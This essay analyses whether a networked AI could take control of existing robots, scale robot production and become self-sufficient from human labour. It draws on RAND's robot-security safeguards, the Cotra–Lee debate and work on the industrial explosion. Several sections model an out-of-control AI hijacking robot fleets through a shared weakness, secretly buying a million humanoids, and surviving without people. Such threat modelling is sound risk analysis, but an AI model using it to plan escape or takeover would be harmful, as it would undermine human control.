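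Robots do better in unfamiliar places than most roboticists would have expected a few years ago. In 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that robots running π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. After training on recordings from about 100 places, the model did almost as well as a version trained in the test home itself. A later model, π*0.6, also learned from its own successes and failures, which more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The company says robots running π*0.6 made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

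Companies choose what they film, so a video of a robot emptying a dishwasher doesn't show how often it drops a plate. Outside tests have produced lower scores. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania ran more than 300 trials of an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0, in their lab. On average, it got a little over 40 per cent of the way through a task. Later that year, in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a Stanford-led contest with 50 simulated household jobs, the winning entry, built on π0.5, scored 26 per cent, including credit for partly finished jobs. Both tests were harder than a typical demonstration because the testers chose the tasks. Newer models would probably do better.

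Records of working robots are more useful, even when companies publish them, because they include the failures.

| Robot and task | Who reported it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon arm putting goods on crowded shelves | Amazon's engineers, 2025 | About 86% of attempts succeeded; 224 items an hour, against 243 for people |
| Figure humanoid loading metal parts at a BMW plant | Figure, 2025 | More than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours |
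| UBTech humanoid stacking boxes and checking quality | UBTech, early 2026 | 30 to 50% as productive as a person |

Amazon's arm nearly matches a person's speed, but it does a single task at a station designed for it, and people handle the items it can't place. UBTech's humanoid can walk to different jobs but does them at half a person's pace or less. Broadly, robots that can do more kinds of work do each of them less well. The IFR likewise said in a September 2026 release that most uses of humanoids remain specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely.

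An 86 per cent success rate is less of a problem if the robot can detect its mistakes and try again. If a job takes 30 grasps and each works 98 per cent of the time, the robot would finish without a failed grasp only 55 per cent of the time. If it could detect a failed grasp and retry once, each grasp would work 99.96 per cent of the time and the whole job 99 per cent. A second try doesn't help if the first has broken the glass or stripped the thread of the only spare bolt. Robots can therefore be useful for sorting parcels long before people would trust them to repair a chlorine pump.

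### The dispute over minds and hands

Humanoids may do so little useful work because their software is too poor or because their bodies are. The difference matters for a networked AI because better software can reach every existing robot in a day, while better bodies have to be manufactured. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about the cause in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra thinks cognition is the larger obstacle, as she believes it was for driverless cars. Lee thinks the bodies also fall far short of what is needed.

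Lee's first point is that a human hand has many touch sensors and moves precisely in many directions, which lets people pick up an egg without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the fullest version of this argument in a September 2025 essay. He noted that a hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took much longer to light a match. Developers train their models largely on video, which doesn't record touch, and Brooks doubts that more video will make up for that. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, mentioned the usual reply that a robot hand might compensate by combining pressure sensors with other kinds. Driverless cars similarly make up for their lack of human eyes with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

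Remote control is a rough test of who is right. If a person operating a robot remotely can do a job that its own software can't, the body is good enough for that job and the software is what falls short. In 2024, Stanford researchers built Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with simple two-fingered grippers that cost about $32,000. People could cook a meal by operating it, but it was much less reliable at cooking on its own. That supports Cotra, as does the frequent use of human operators for today's humanoids. But people working through a robot are usually slower and clumsier than with their own hands, and they avoid some jobs, such as finding a dropped screw by touch. Better software could make these robots much more useful, but probably not as useful as a skilled mechanic.

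Remote control can't settle Lee's second point, about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Figure found at BMW that the forearm, which packs many moving parts and cables into a small space, failed more often than any other part. The number of repairers that a fleet keeps busy is

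repairers = robots × hours per repair ÷ working hours between failures

If 100,000 humanoids each break down after 40 hours of work, and each repair takes one person four hours, the fleet keeps 10,000 people busy at any moment. With the same repair time, 100,000 good industrial arms, which can run for about 50,000 hours between failures, would keep eight people busy. The 40-hour figure is illustrative, since makers rarely publish the real one, but the calculation shows why Lee emphasizes repair so much. A clever AI could diagnose faults faster and order parts earlier, but someone would still have to replace the broken parts.

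Balance is another difficulty for walking robots, which stay upright by constantly shifting their weight and can injure anyone nearby if they fall. Brooks pointed out that a robot twice as tall weighs about eight times as much, so the harmless falls of small robots are little evidence that large ones are safe. He advised people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid. Wheeled robots avoid most of the problem but can't climb stairs or ladders.

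Robots may not need human-like hands. Dishwashers clean dishes without them, and Amazon's shelf-carrying robots have no arms. Lee grants that very cheap and reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. He says a rapid rise in the number of such robots would be a sign that he was wrong.

Redesign works best in new buildings. A company that builds a warehouse for robots can choose the floor, the shelves and the boxes, but a city's waterworks may have valves in narrow pits that engineers designed 60 years ago for human arms. Replacing them all would be a huge construction project, and people would have to do most of it. An AI that relies on simple grippers would therefore find it easier to run plants built for robots than to take over existing ones.

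Lee also expects specialised machines to remain cheaper than humanoids for most work, with a person bringing parts and fixing breakdowns. Sales so far fit that view, but they are weak evidence against Cotra, who expects better software to make general robots worth buying. Driverless cars are a precedent for both views, because their software improved enough for them to carry paying passengers, but progress was hard to predict. Lee recalls that Waymo's software handled about 99 per cent of cases ten years ago and that nobody could predict how long the rest would take.

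### One update for millions of robots

Robots that share software can all gain a skill or go wrong at the same time. In RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer and colleagues compare robots to the arms and legs of a body and AI to its brain. They warn that an attacker, which might be a hostile state or an out-of-control AI, could exploit a weakness common to many robots and give them all new instructions, which they would then carry out with some intelligence. They consider the danger greatest for robots that combine free movement, skilled handling of objects, and enough onboard computing power to run a general AI.

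The first part of this argument has good support. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft. In February 2026 The Verge reported that a hobbyist trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum found he could reach about 7,000 others. Both cases also suggest a limit. The faulty update stopped the computers without giving anyone control of them, and the vacuums could invade people's privacy with their cameras but could do little with their wheels and brushes.

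RAND recommends that makers design robots for safety from the start, that regulators set security standards, and that governments ban the most dangerous combinations of features. The underlying rule is that a robot should have only the abilities its job requires. Most of the specific measures the paper gives as examples have drawbacks.

| Proposed safeguard | Purpose | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
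| Only narrow AI in the robot's controller | Keeps the robot to its own task | Gives up the flexibility that humanoids promise |
| Updates only by cable, at an authorised charging station | Prevents changes while the robot is working | Urgent fixes wait until the robot returns |
| Wireless contact only with authorised controllers | Leaves outsiders fewer ways in | Restricts remote services |
| Limits on speed, reach and force | Reduces the harm from any fault | The robot can do less work |
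| A secure link for human override | Lets people steer a robot away from danger | The link itself needs protection |
| Safe shutdown, with avoiding people as the first priority | Gives a faulty robot or drone somewhere to stop | Drones need places to land or crash |

Two of these measures conflict, because removing wireless links leaves fewer ways to take over a robot, but people need a link to stop one that has gone wrong. The rule about cables would not stop a bad update that the maker had approved, since every charging station would pass it on. Releasing updates to a few robots first would catch many such faults, though not one that stayed hidden until a set date.

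The RAND team acknowledges the larger difficulties. Skill and mobility make robots both valuable and dangerous, so almost any restriction would make them less useful. Some makers would ignore a ban, others would follow its wording but evade its purpose, and inspectors could hardly check millions of machines. The team still wants governments to act early, because designs and standards are cheaper to change before the robots are in use.

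Today's robots are poorly suited to control by one networked AI. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) lists 944 makers of service robots, 80 per cent of which have 500 employees or fewer, so no single update could reach more than a fraction of the world's machines. Robots are somewhat less varied than this count suggests, because a few large firms sell many of them and small firms often buy the same chips and software. But hardly any robots have all three of the features that worry RAND. RAND's chart of potential bodies for AI combines mobile robots, driverless vehicles and drones, most of which have no hands. Factory arms can handle objects but mostly stay where they are. Humanoids come closest to having all three features, but the 7,000 sold in 2025 often need a person to operate them.

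A software update can change how a robot uses its body, but it can't add hardware, such as an arm on a vacuum cleaner or legs on a welding robot. An AI could therefore use today's machines mostly for disruption, such as stopping warehouses or leaving taxis in the road. That could be dangerous, especially with heavy vehicles, but it would not give the AI a workforce.

The premise could become more realistic within several years, both because companies are building more robots and because developers are trying to make foundation models that work in many kinds of robot body. If a few of these models came to run most robots, machines from hundreds of makers would share the same weights and weaknesses, and the number of makers would no longer be much of a guide to the risk. Lee's forecast suggests otherwise. If specialised machines stay cheaper, most buyers will have no reason to pay for legs,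 hands and a powerful on-board computer, and the combination that RAND fears will stay uncommon without a ban.

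## How fast robots could build more robots

An AI would need new robots to assemble a large robot workforce. How fast it could get them depends on a supply chain that starts at the mine, and most of the suppliers in it have never made a robot. This is also true in the popular scenario, where automated factories build robots and the robots build more factories.

### From ore to finished robot

The magnet in a joint motor has a long supply chain, which is typical of robot parts. Miners dig up rare-earth ore and machines crush it. A chemical plant dissolves the ore and separates neodymium from chemically similar elements in hundreds of tanks, and a smelter turns the result into metal. A magnet maker mixes the metal with iron and boron, grinds the alloy to powder, presses it, bakes it and cuts it to size. A motor maker buys the magnets, and a robot maker buys the motors. Most of this happens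 in China. When Tesla began making its humanoid, Optimus, on a production line in October 2026, Elon Musk listed the supply of Chinese magnets among the unsolved problems, according to iXBT's *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026).

The entries below describe well-equipped sites, and many are much less automated.

| Step | What machines already do | What an AI could do over a network | What still needs people |
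|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | Haul ore in driverless trucks at some large mines | Plan the digging, buy ore | Blasting, repairs, replacing worn parts |
| Refining | Keep temperatures and flows steady | Adjust the process, order chemicals | Cleaning tanks, fixing leaks |
| Making parts | Cut metal from a digital design, move chips through a plant | Design parts, send files, place orders | Setting up and maintaining the machines |
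| Assembly | Weld, lift, drive screws | Schedule the line, spot faults on camera | Routing cables, fitting awkward parts, rework |
| Delivery | Sort and move goods inside warehouses | Book transport | Loading, most driving, installation |

An AI with money could do most of the work in the third column today, because human buyers and planners already do it from a desk. It could order 10,000 motors in a minute, but the supplier could deliver them quickly only if it had stock or idle machines and no earlier orders to fill.

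Assembly is the part of manufacturing that comes closest to running without people. In 2012 the New York Times described a Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, where 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers day and night. Several dozen people still worked there on each shift, about a tenth as many as at a sister factory in China. That reduction was for a product that Philips made in huge numbers to a fixed design. Even with no workers, the factory could not have built a copy of itself, because other companies supplied its materials and robots. The Japanese company FANUC, which uses robots to build robots, has reportedly run production unattended for up to 30 days at a time, after which people have to return.

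Factories that make humanoid robots depend much more on people. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) give the example of RoboFab, an American factory where the company Agility plans to employ 500 people. RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year and aims for 10,000. They assume it will make 6,000 a year, which would be 12 for each employee.

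A month of one person's work is very little labour for assembling a machine meant to replace a worker. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. If a humanoid could do all of RoboFab's work at that pace, it could assemble six more in a year. So final assembly would not hold back self-multiplying robots for long. Making the parts takes far more labour and machinery, spread across many companies.

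### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimate yearly production of five kinds of robot and the doubling time implied by the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Robots | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

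The figure for humanoids is more than twice IFR's narrower count of 7,000. Denain and Rivière think the rapid growth in humanoids is probably an anomaly. It started from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted the machines for research or publicity.

Growth has stayed fast in 2026, though estimates differ. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,000 humanoid robots for the first half of the year. For the same period, Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and the research firm IDC nearly 25,000, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026). China's industry ministry says that China alone made more than 40,000, and it expects over 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard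 barring humanoid robots* (2026).

Some of the gap may be unsold robots, because the ministry counts production and the research firms count shipments. Definitions of a humanoid also differ. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, had built roughly 18,000 humanoids by August, excluding robots on wheels, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Counterpoint's ranking includes Galbot, whose models include a two-armed robot on wheels.

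Counterpoint's latest count is more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). The firm expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times its figure for 2025, which corresponds to a doubling time of a little over seven months.

A short doubling time is weak evidence of future growth when the numbers are small. In November 2026 the Chinese company PrimeBOT announced its 10,000th home robot two weeks after its 5,000th, according to Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*. If its total kept doubling every two weeks, PrimeBOT would have made about 670 billion robots a year later.

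Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million, roughly one for every nine motor vehicles the world makes, would be a 625-fold increase, or about 9.3 doublings. How soon production could reach that level depends heavily on how long the present pace of growth lasts.

| Doubling time | Time from 16,000 to 10 million a year | Reached in about |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.6 years | 2030 |
| 9 months | 7 years | 2032 |
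| 12 months | 9.3 years | 2034 |

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers wanted as many as they could get. They assumed human managers and workers would run the expansion.

New factories would take months or years to build. Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Tesla chose conversion, and according to iXBT it needed only 46 days to remove the California lines that had made two of its car models. But Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, with about 10,000 components and production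 details still to sort out.

To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Based on battery and car plants, Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take 40,000 people to build the factories and between 40,000 and 120,000 to run them. If the factories needed as many staff per square foot as RoboFab plans to have, they would need nearly 800,000 people. The true number is probably well below that, because large factories usually need fewer people for each unit they make, but nobody has yet run a humanoid factory at this scale.

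Assembly lines can already make more robots than buyers want. Heute's *China baut Roboter im 15-Minuten-Takt* (2026) describes a line in Shenzhen that finishes a robot every 15 minutes. If it never stopped, it would make about 35,000 a year, twice the number of humanoids made worldwide in 2025.

Parts are a tighter limit, especially reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot needs a reducer, a set of gears that trades speed for strength, at each main joint. Denain and Rivière assume that a fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for joints that carry a lot of weight, and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids only if car makers, factories and all other buyers bought none. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not run short even at far higher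 volumes.

Tesla's goal of 20,000 a week, or about a million a year, is twice that limit. Optimus's hands make the problem worse. Denain and Rivière note that the current version has about 50 actuators (the motors that move the joints) in each hand, and that the demand for reducers per robot could triple or more if enough makers followed this approach. Tesla Mag's *Optimus* (2026) reports that the hand is still the hardest part to get right, and that Tesla has not published how many robots it has made.

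But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Other manufacturers are also moving into robot parts. Global Times' *China’s hidden robotics engine* (2026) describes a maker of vacuum-cleaner motors that now supplies motors for robot hands, and a company known for heated towel rails that will make load-bearing joint parts for a North American humanoid. Robot parts often account for less than 1 per cent of such firms' sales, so the firms could make many more of them if orders came.

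Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to grow at least fourfold by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. In a scramble for robots, it might grow 10- to 30-fold. They suppose the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full production growth. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably simpler hands.

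They also derived a higher range, 10 to 30 million, from past emergencies. American output of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before the Second World War, and then 2.8-fold a year. Even with wartime urgency and government money, the United States took four years to develop synthetic rubber from almost nothing. The lower range is more convincing because it accounts for actual parts and factories, but a machine that could replace most manual workers might attract more investment than any of these examples did.

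### Closure

Denain and Rivière set aside the loop in which robots make more robots, which is central to the popular picture. The important measure for this loop is closure, the share of its own parts, materials and energy that an automated system can produce without outside supply.

The idea goes back to *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, a study by NASA and university engineers in the summer of 1980. One team designed a factory for the Moon that would dig up soil, extract metals, make parts and build a copy of itself. The starting equipment would weigh about 100 tonnes, and the team aimed for one copy a year. They thought the factory could produce 90 to 96 per cent of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth, mainly light parts that are hard to make, such as electronics and precision bearings.

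Even a small missing share can stop exponential growth. Suppose that a robot weighs 60 kilograms and an automated complex can make 95 per cent of it. The other 5 per cent, 3 kilograms, has to come from outside. The most the complex can build in a year is

outside supply ÷ (weight of a robot × (1 − closure))

If outside suppliers provide 300 tonnes a year and each new robot needs 3 kg, the robots can build at most 100,000 more a year, however many are already at work. The table starts with 100,000 robots, each able to build one more a year.

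| After | With unlimited outside parts | With 300 tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 years | 400,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 years | 800,000 | 400,000 |
| 5 years | 3.2 million | 600,000 |

To keep doubling, the complex would need its suppliers to double their output every year too. If the robots learned to make 99 per cent of themselves, the limit would rise to 500,000 a year, but a population that doubles yearly would reach that limit in just over two years.

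A part's weight is also a poor guide to how hard it is to make. The processor in a robot's head weighs a few grams but comes from a plant that costs billions of dollars. Tesla is moving towards higher closure by building a chip factory in Texas with SpaceX, partly to supply Optimus, but that factory will need machines, chemicals and silicon from many other companies.

The world economy has full closure, because people do whatever machines can't. An AI with 95 per cent closure that worked through ordinary companies could therefore buy the missing 5 per cent from suppliers and pay them to expand. If it had to be self-sufficient, it could build no complete robots once its stock of those parts ran out.

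### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, sets out how the loop might run if it closed. AI would first raise output by directing human workers. Fully automatic factories would then take over, and eventually very small machines might build almost anything. A whole network of factories and machines would make the parts for the next network, rather than each robot copying itself.

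They expect all this to start after AI has begun to speed up its own development, and to go more slowly than that. Office and research work is easier to automate than physical work because people have left written records of it, and a program can practise without breaking anything. The underlying technology also improves faster than robot technology. By their figures, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI programs doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a model as soon as it is trained, but making a million robots would take years even with a perfect design.

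Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of the robot population in two ways, both of which assume that AI can control machines as well as people control their bodies. One starts from factories. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 to add about $2.6 trillion of value. If they had produced nothing but more buildings and equipment, they would have needed about two years to match what they had:

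5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

AI might make the factories two to four times more productive, which would bring the figure down to a year or less. But the calculation covers only manufacturers' own equipment. Their suppliers' mines, power stations and railways would have to grow too, and they tend to need more equipment for each dollar of output.

The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average person, would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar then raise the figure to one or two years to account for the cost of building factories quickly instead of renting space in existing ones, and lower it to about one year to account for free AI planning.

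These assumptions are far from how robots perform today. A robot that ran day and night at half a person's pace would do $60,000 of work and take 20 months to pay for itself, not counting the construction of a factory. Wages are also an unreliable measure of how fast machines can copy themselves, since labour would become cheaper as the robots multiplied.

Neither estimate subtracts the robots that wear out, though durability could matter as much as building speed. If 1,000 robots can build 1,000 more in a year but each lasts only two years, about 500 of the new robots just replace worn-out ones. The population then grows by half each year and takes 1.7 years to double instead of one.

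Davidson and Hadshar estimate a first doubling time of about a year in their main text, but conclude with "a few years" in an appendix. The longer figure is easier to defend, since they cite doubling times of about two years for products in high demand, such as solar panels and smartphones. Either would be a big change from the world's last doubling of industrial robots, which took six years.

Later doublings could be quicker, because companies usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. If the cost of building a robot halved, the same factories could make twice as many and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population to double between one and five times before the cost halves, based on cost records in other industries. The table shows how long nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take if the first took a year.

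| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years |
| 3, as in the economy as a whole | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| Cost never falls | 9 years |

Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, as fruit fly and rat populations do. The comparison is weak because a rat grows from food that other organisms have already turned into complex molecules, while a robot needs magnets and chips. They admit that one kind of equipment whose costs fall more slowly than a robot's could hold back everything else.

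### What industries buy from each other

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids the problem of missing suppliers by using input-output tables, the government's record of what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. The US tables Binder uses cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment each industry holds. If car making expands, the tables can be used to calculate how much more steel it needs, how much more ore and electricity the steelworks then need, and so on.

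Suppose a simple economy has a single product, and machines worth $100 make $120 of it a year. The economy uses up $30 of this as materials and energy and another $10 to replace worn machines, which leaves $80. If all of that went into new machines, the economy would grow by 80 per cent a year and double in about 14 months. If people consumed half of the $80, doubling would take about two years. Binder does the same calculation for hundreds of products at once to find the fastest rate at which every industry could grow together.

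He estimates that if robots replaced all human workers, physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows far more slowly mainly because there aren't enough workers to staff extra factories. Making the robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result, since they are a small part of total output.

This estimate agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's figure of about a year and has better evidence behind it, though both rely on American industrial data and the same large assumption. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, and that robot bodies are already good enough. If Timothy B. Lee is right that robots' hands and durability fall far short, the calculation describes an economy that nobody can yet build. The tables also group different products together, such as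 precision reducers and ordinary gearboxes, so a shortage of just one would not show up.

Binder does not expect the whole economy to double in the first year, because it makes few autonomous robots and not many of the machine tools needed to build them. In his model, overall production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. This is faster than Denain and Rivière thought likely by 2030, but Binder assumes AI that can already do all the planning and control.

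He treats incomplete closure as work that machines can't do. If people still had to handle one task in 20, he writes, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the remaining task is easy to learn. If the task were rebuilding a particular kind of furnace that only a few thousand people knew how to rebuild, growth would stop much sooner.

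### Mines, power and permits

Raw materials seem unlikely to limit the first millions of robots. Ten million humanoids of 60 kilograms each would weigh 600,000 tonnes, about 0.03 per cent of the steel the world makes in a year. Supplies of special materials are tighter. If each robot had 3 kilograms of magnets, 10 million would need 30,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth of what magnet makers now produce in a year.

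Mining becomes a bigger problem over several doublings. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. But a new mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and higher prices only partly shorten that time. Robots could dig faster, and owners could expand existing mines first, but an economy that doubled every year would quickly outgrow what those mines could supply.

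Running the robots would take little power. If each used 500 watts on average, 10 million would use 5 gigawatts, less than three times what OpenAI's computers drew at the end of 2025. Smelters, chip plants and new data centres would need much more than the robots. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants cost more to build.

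Governments can also slow robot production. Tesla's factory near Berlin took about two years to start deliveries, while its Shanghai factory took eight months to reach trial production. The Berlin factory received its final environmental approval less than three weeks before the first cars went to customers. From 29 December 2026, companies need a licence to export certain legged robots and robot joints from China, according to Global Times. An AI could order those joints in seconds but would still have to wait for export approval. Binder expects such limits to delay the build-out without stopping it, because the work would move to whichever country allowed it. That is plausible for assembly, but much less so for parts that only one country makes in quantity.

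### Demand for robots that are not yet useful

Companies can currently make more humanoid robots than customers have good uses for. In the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 per cent of humanoids went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Only 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses and logistics, and most of those uses were still trials by December. Heute reports that Chinese regulators have warned that the market is overheating.

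Forecasts are still rising. In April, IDC (2026) predicted shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030. By September, it had raised its forecast to more than 750,000, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Even the higher figure is half of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable after a jump in demand, so the robots' usefulness may limit production more than factory capacity does. A few million humanoids a year by 2030 is realistic if the robots soon become good at ordinary manual work. Otherwise, several hundred thousand is a more reasonable guess.

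A networked AI might try to create the demand by buying the robots itself. A million humanoids would cost $20 billion at $20,000 each, the price Tesla is reportedly aiming for. An AI doing paid work through millions of copies could conceivably earn that much. But the order would require twice the world's present output of two kinds of reducer, so gear makers would have to turn away their other customers, and prices would jump. People in ordinary factories would need a year or more to build the robots, which would give competitors, banks and governments time to ask who was buying them.

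## How much human labour an AI would still need

The workers in those gear and robot factories are a small part of the workforce that keeps AI running. Others repair power lines, clean cooling systems, mine quartz and mix the chemicals that chip plants use. An AI could do without people only if it replaced all these workers, but it could control a great deal while they kept working.

### What would have to keep running

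In January 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The definition covers the AI systems, their chips, the industries that make and power the chips, and the robots that maintain those industries. Cotra says AI clearly lacks the necessary abilities today.

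The milestone depends on what equipment people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might know how to run every power station, but if people still did the repairs and then died, it would have too few robots to replace them. Cotra expects the delay between AI having the ability and having enough robots to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chip makers would hurry to automate their own work.

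The table shows what would fail if everyone disappeared tomorrow. The times are rough and would vary a great deal between sites.

| What the AI needs | What people do for it now | How soon it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | Deliver fuel, repair lines, restart stations | Hours to weeks |
| Backup power | Refill diesel tanks | Often a day or two |
| Cooling | Replace pumps and filters, fix leaks | Weeks to months |
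| Spare parts | Make, store and deliver them | Months to years, as stocks run out |
| Chips | Replace failed ones and make more | Years |

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. If each lasts six years, maintaining a stock of one million chips requires about 167,000 replacements a year.

To grow, the AIs would have to do more. Cotra suggests that they could at first fit more copies on the same chips by making their code more efficient or training smaller models to imitate themselves. After that they would need new chips, buildings and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for exhausted mines, cope with their own pollution and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

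Later in 2026 Cotra described degrees of independence, also in Planned Obsolescence. Her measure is the share of an industry's output that would disappear if people stopped working in it:

loss = 1 − (output without people ÷ output with people)

Without people, farming would still lose 100 per cent of its output, because tractors and harvesters can't grow crops by themselves. Cotra calls machines "adequate" once the loss drops below 100 per cent, even if they produce very little. They reach "parity" when removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output.

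An AI population could survive on very low output. Suppose the chip industry makes 10 million AI chips a year with human workers and could make 100,000 without them. Output would fall by 99 per cent, but if each chip lasted six years, 100,000 a year would keep 600,000 running indefinitely. AI could therefore become self-sufficient while people were still far better at most of the work.

### Chips and unwritten know-how

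Chips are probably the hardest part of the system to replace. Refineries turn quartz into very pure silicon, and other companies melt the silicon, grow it into large crystals and slice the crystals into wafers. A chip plant builds circuits on each wafer in layers over about three months. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, and etch or add material. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced projection machines, and each machine has about 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries.

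Making an advanced chip can take a thousand steps or more, so each step has to be extremely reliable. If every step has the same independent chance of ruining a chip, the share of working chips after 1,000 steps is as follows.

| Chance of ruining the chip at each step | Share of chips that work |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 1% | 0.004% |

A newcomer to chipmaking that got each of 1,000 steps right 99 per cent of the time would produce about one working chip in 23,000. Engineers do much better by learning, for example, that one machine needs a slightly different setting from its neighbour. AI Impacts notes that much of this knowledge exists only in engineers' minds, that they pass it on through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it.

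In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how serious this obstacle is. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn a new job from textbooks and experiments, though it would do the job badly at first.

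Lee was unsure how profitable replacing the remaining staff at chip plants would be. He suspected that the plants had already automated most routine tasks, so replacing those workers would save wages without making production much faster. Cotra answered that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, cannot keep up with demand, and that companies need many more plants. Lee agreed that new plants would be profitable, but suggested that the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise elsewhere might be what limits their construction.

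Cotra's first reply is more convincing for chip plants than for their thousands of suppliers. A firm that sells a special valve mainly to other industries has less reason to train an AI on how it makes the valve. Learning by experiment is also slow when a wafer takes three months to finish, although a plant can test many variations at once. An AI that worked beside the engineers for years could record much of what they know, so the obstacle would shrink as long as people kept teaching it.

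### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work alongside intellectual work as AI becomes much more intelligent. She points out that language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time, from very broad training, and expects general-purpose robots to learn mining, construction and maintenance in a similar way. In her later post, she adds that AIs that had taken over AI research could probably learn new skills from far less data. Production would then depend mainly on installing AI in enough places and building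 enough machines for it to operate. That could still take years, since Denain and Rivière expect robots to help build other robots only after many capable ones are in use.

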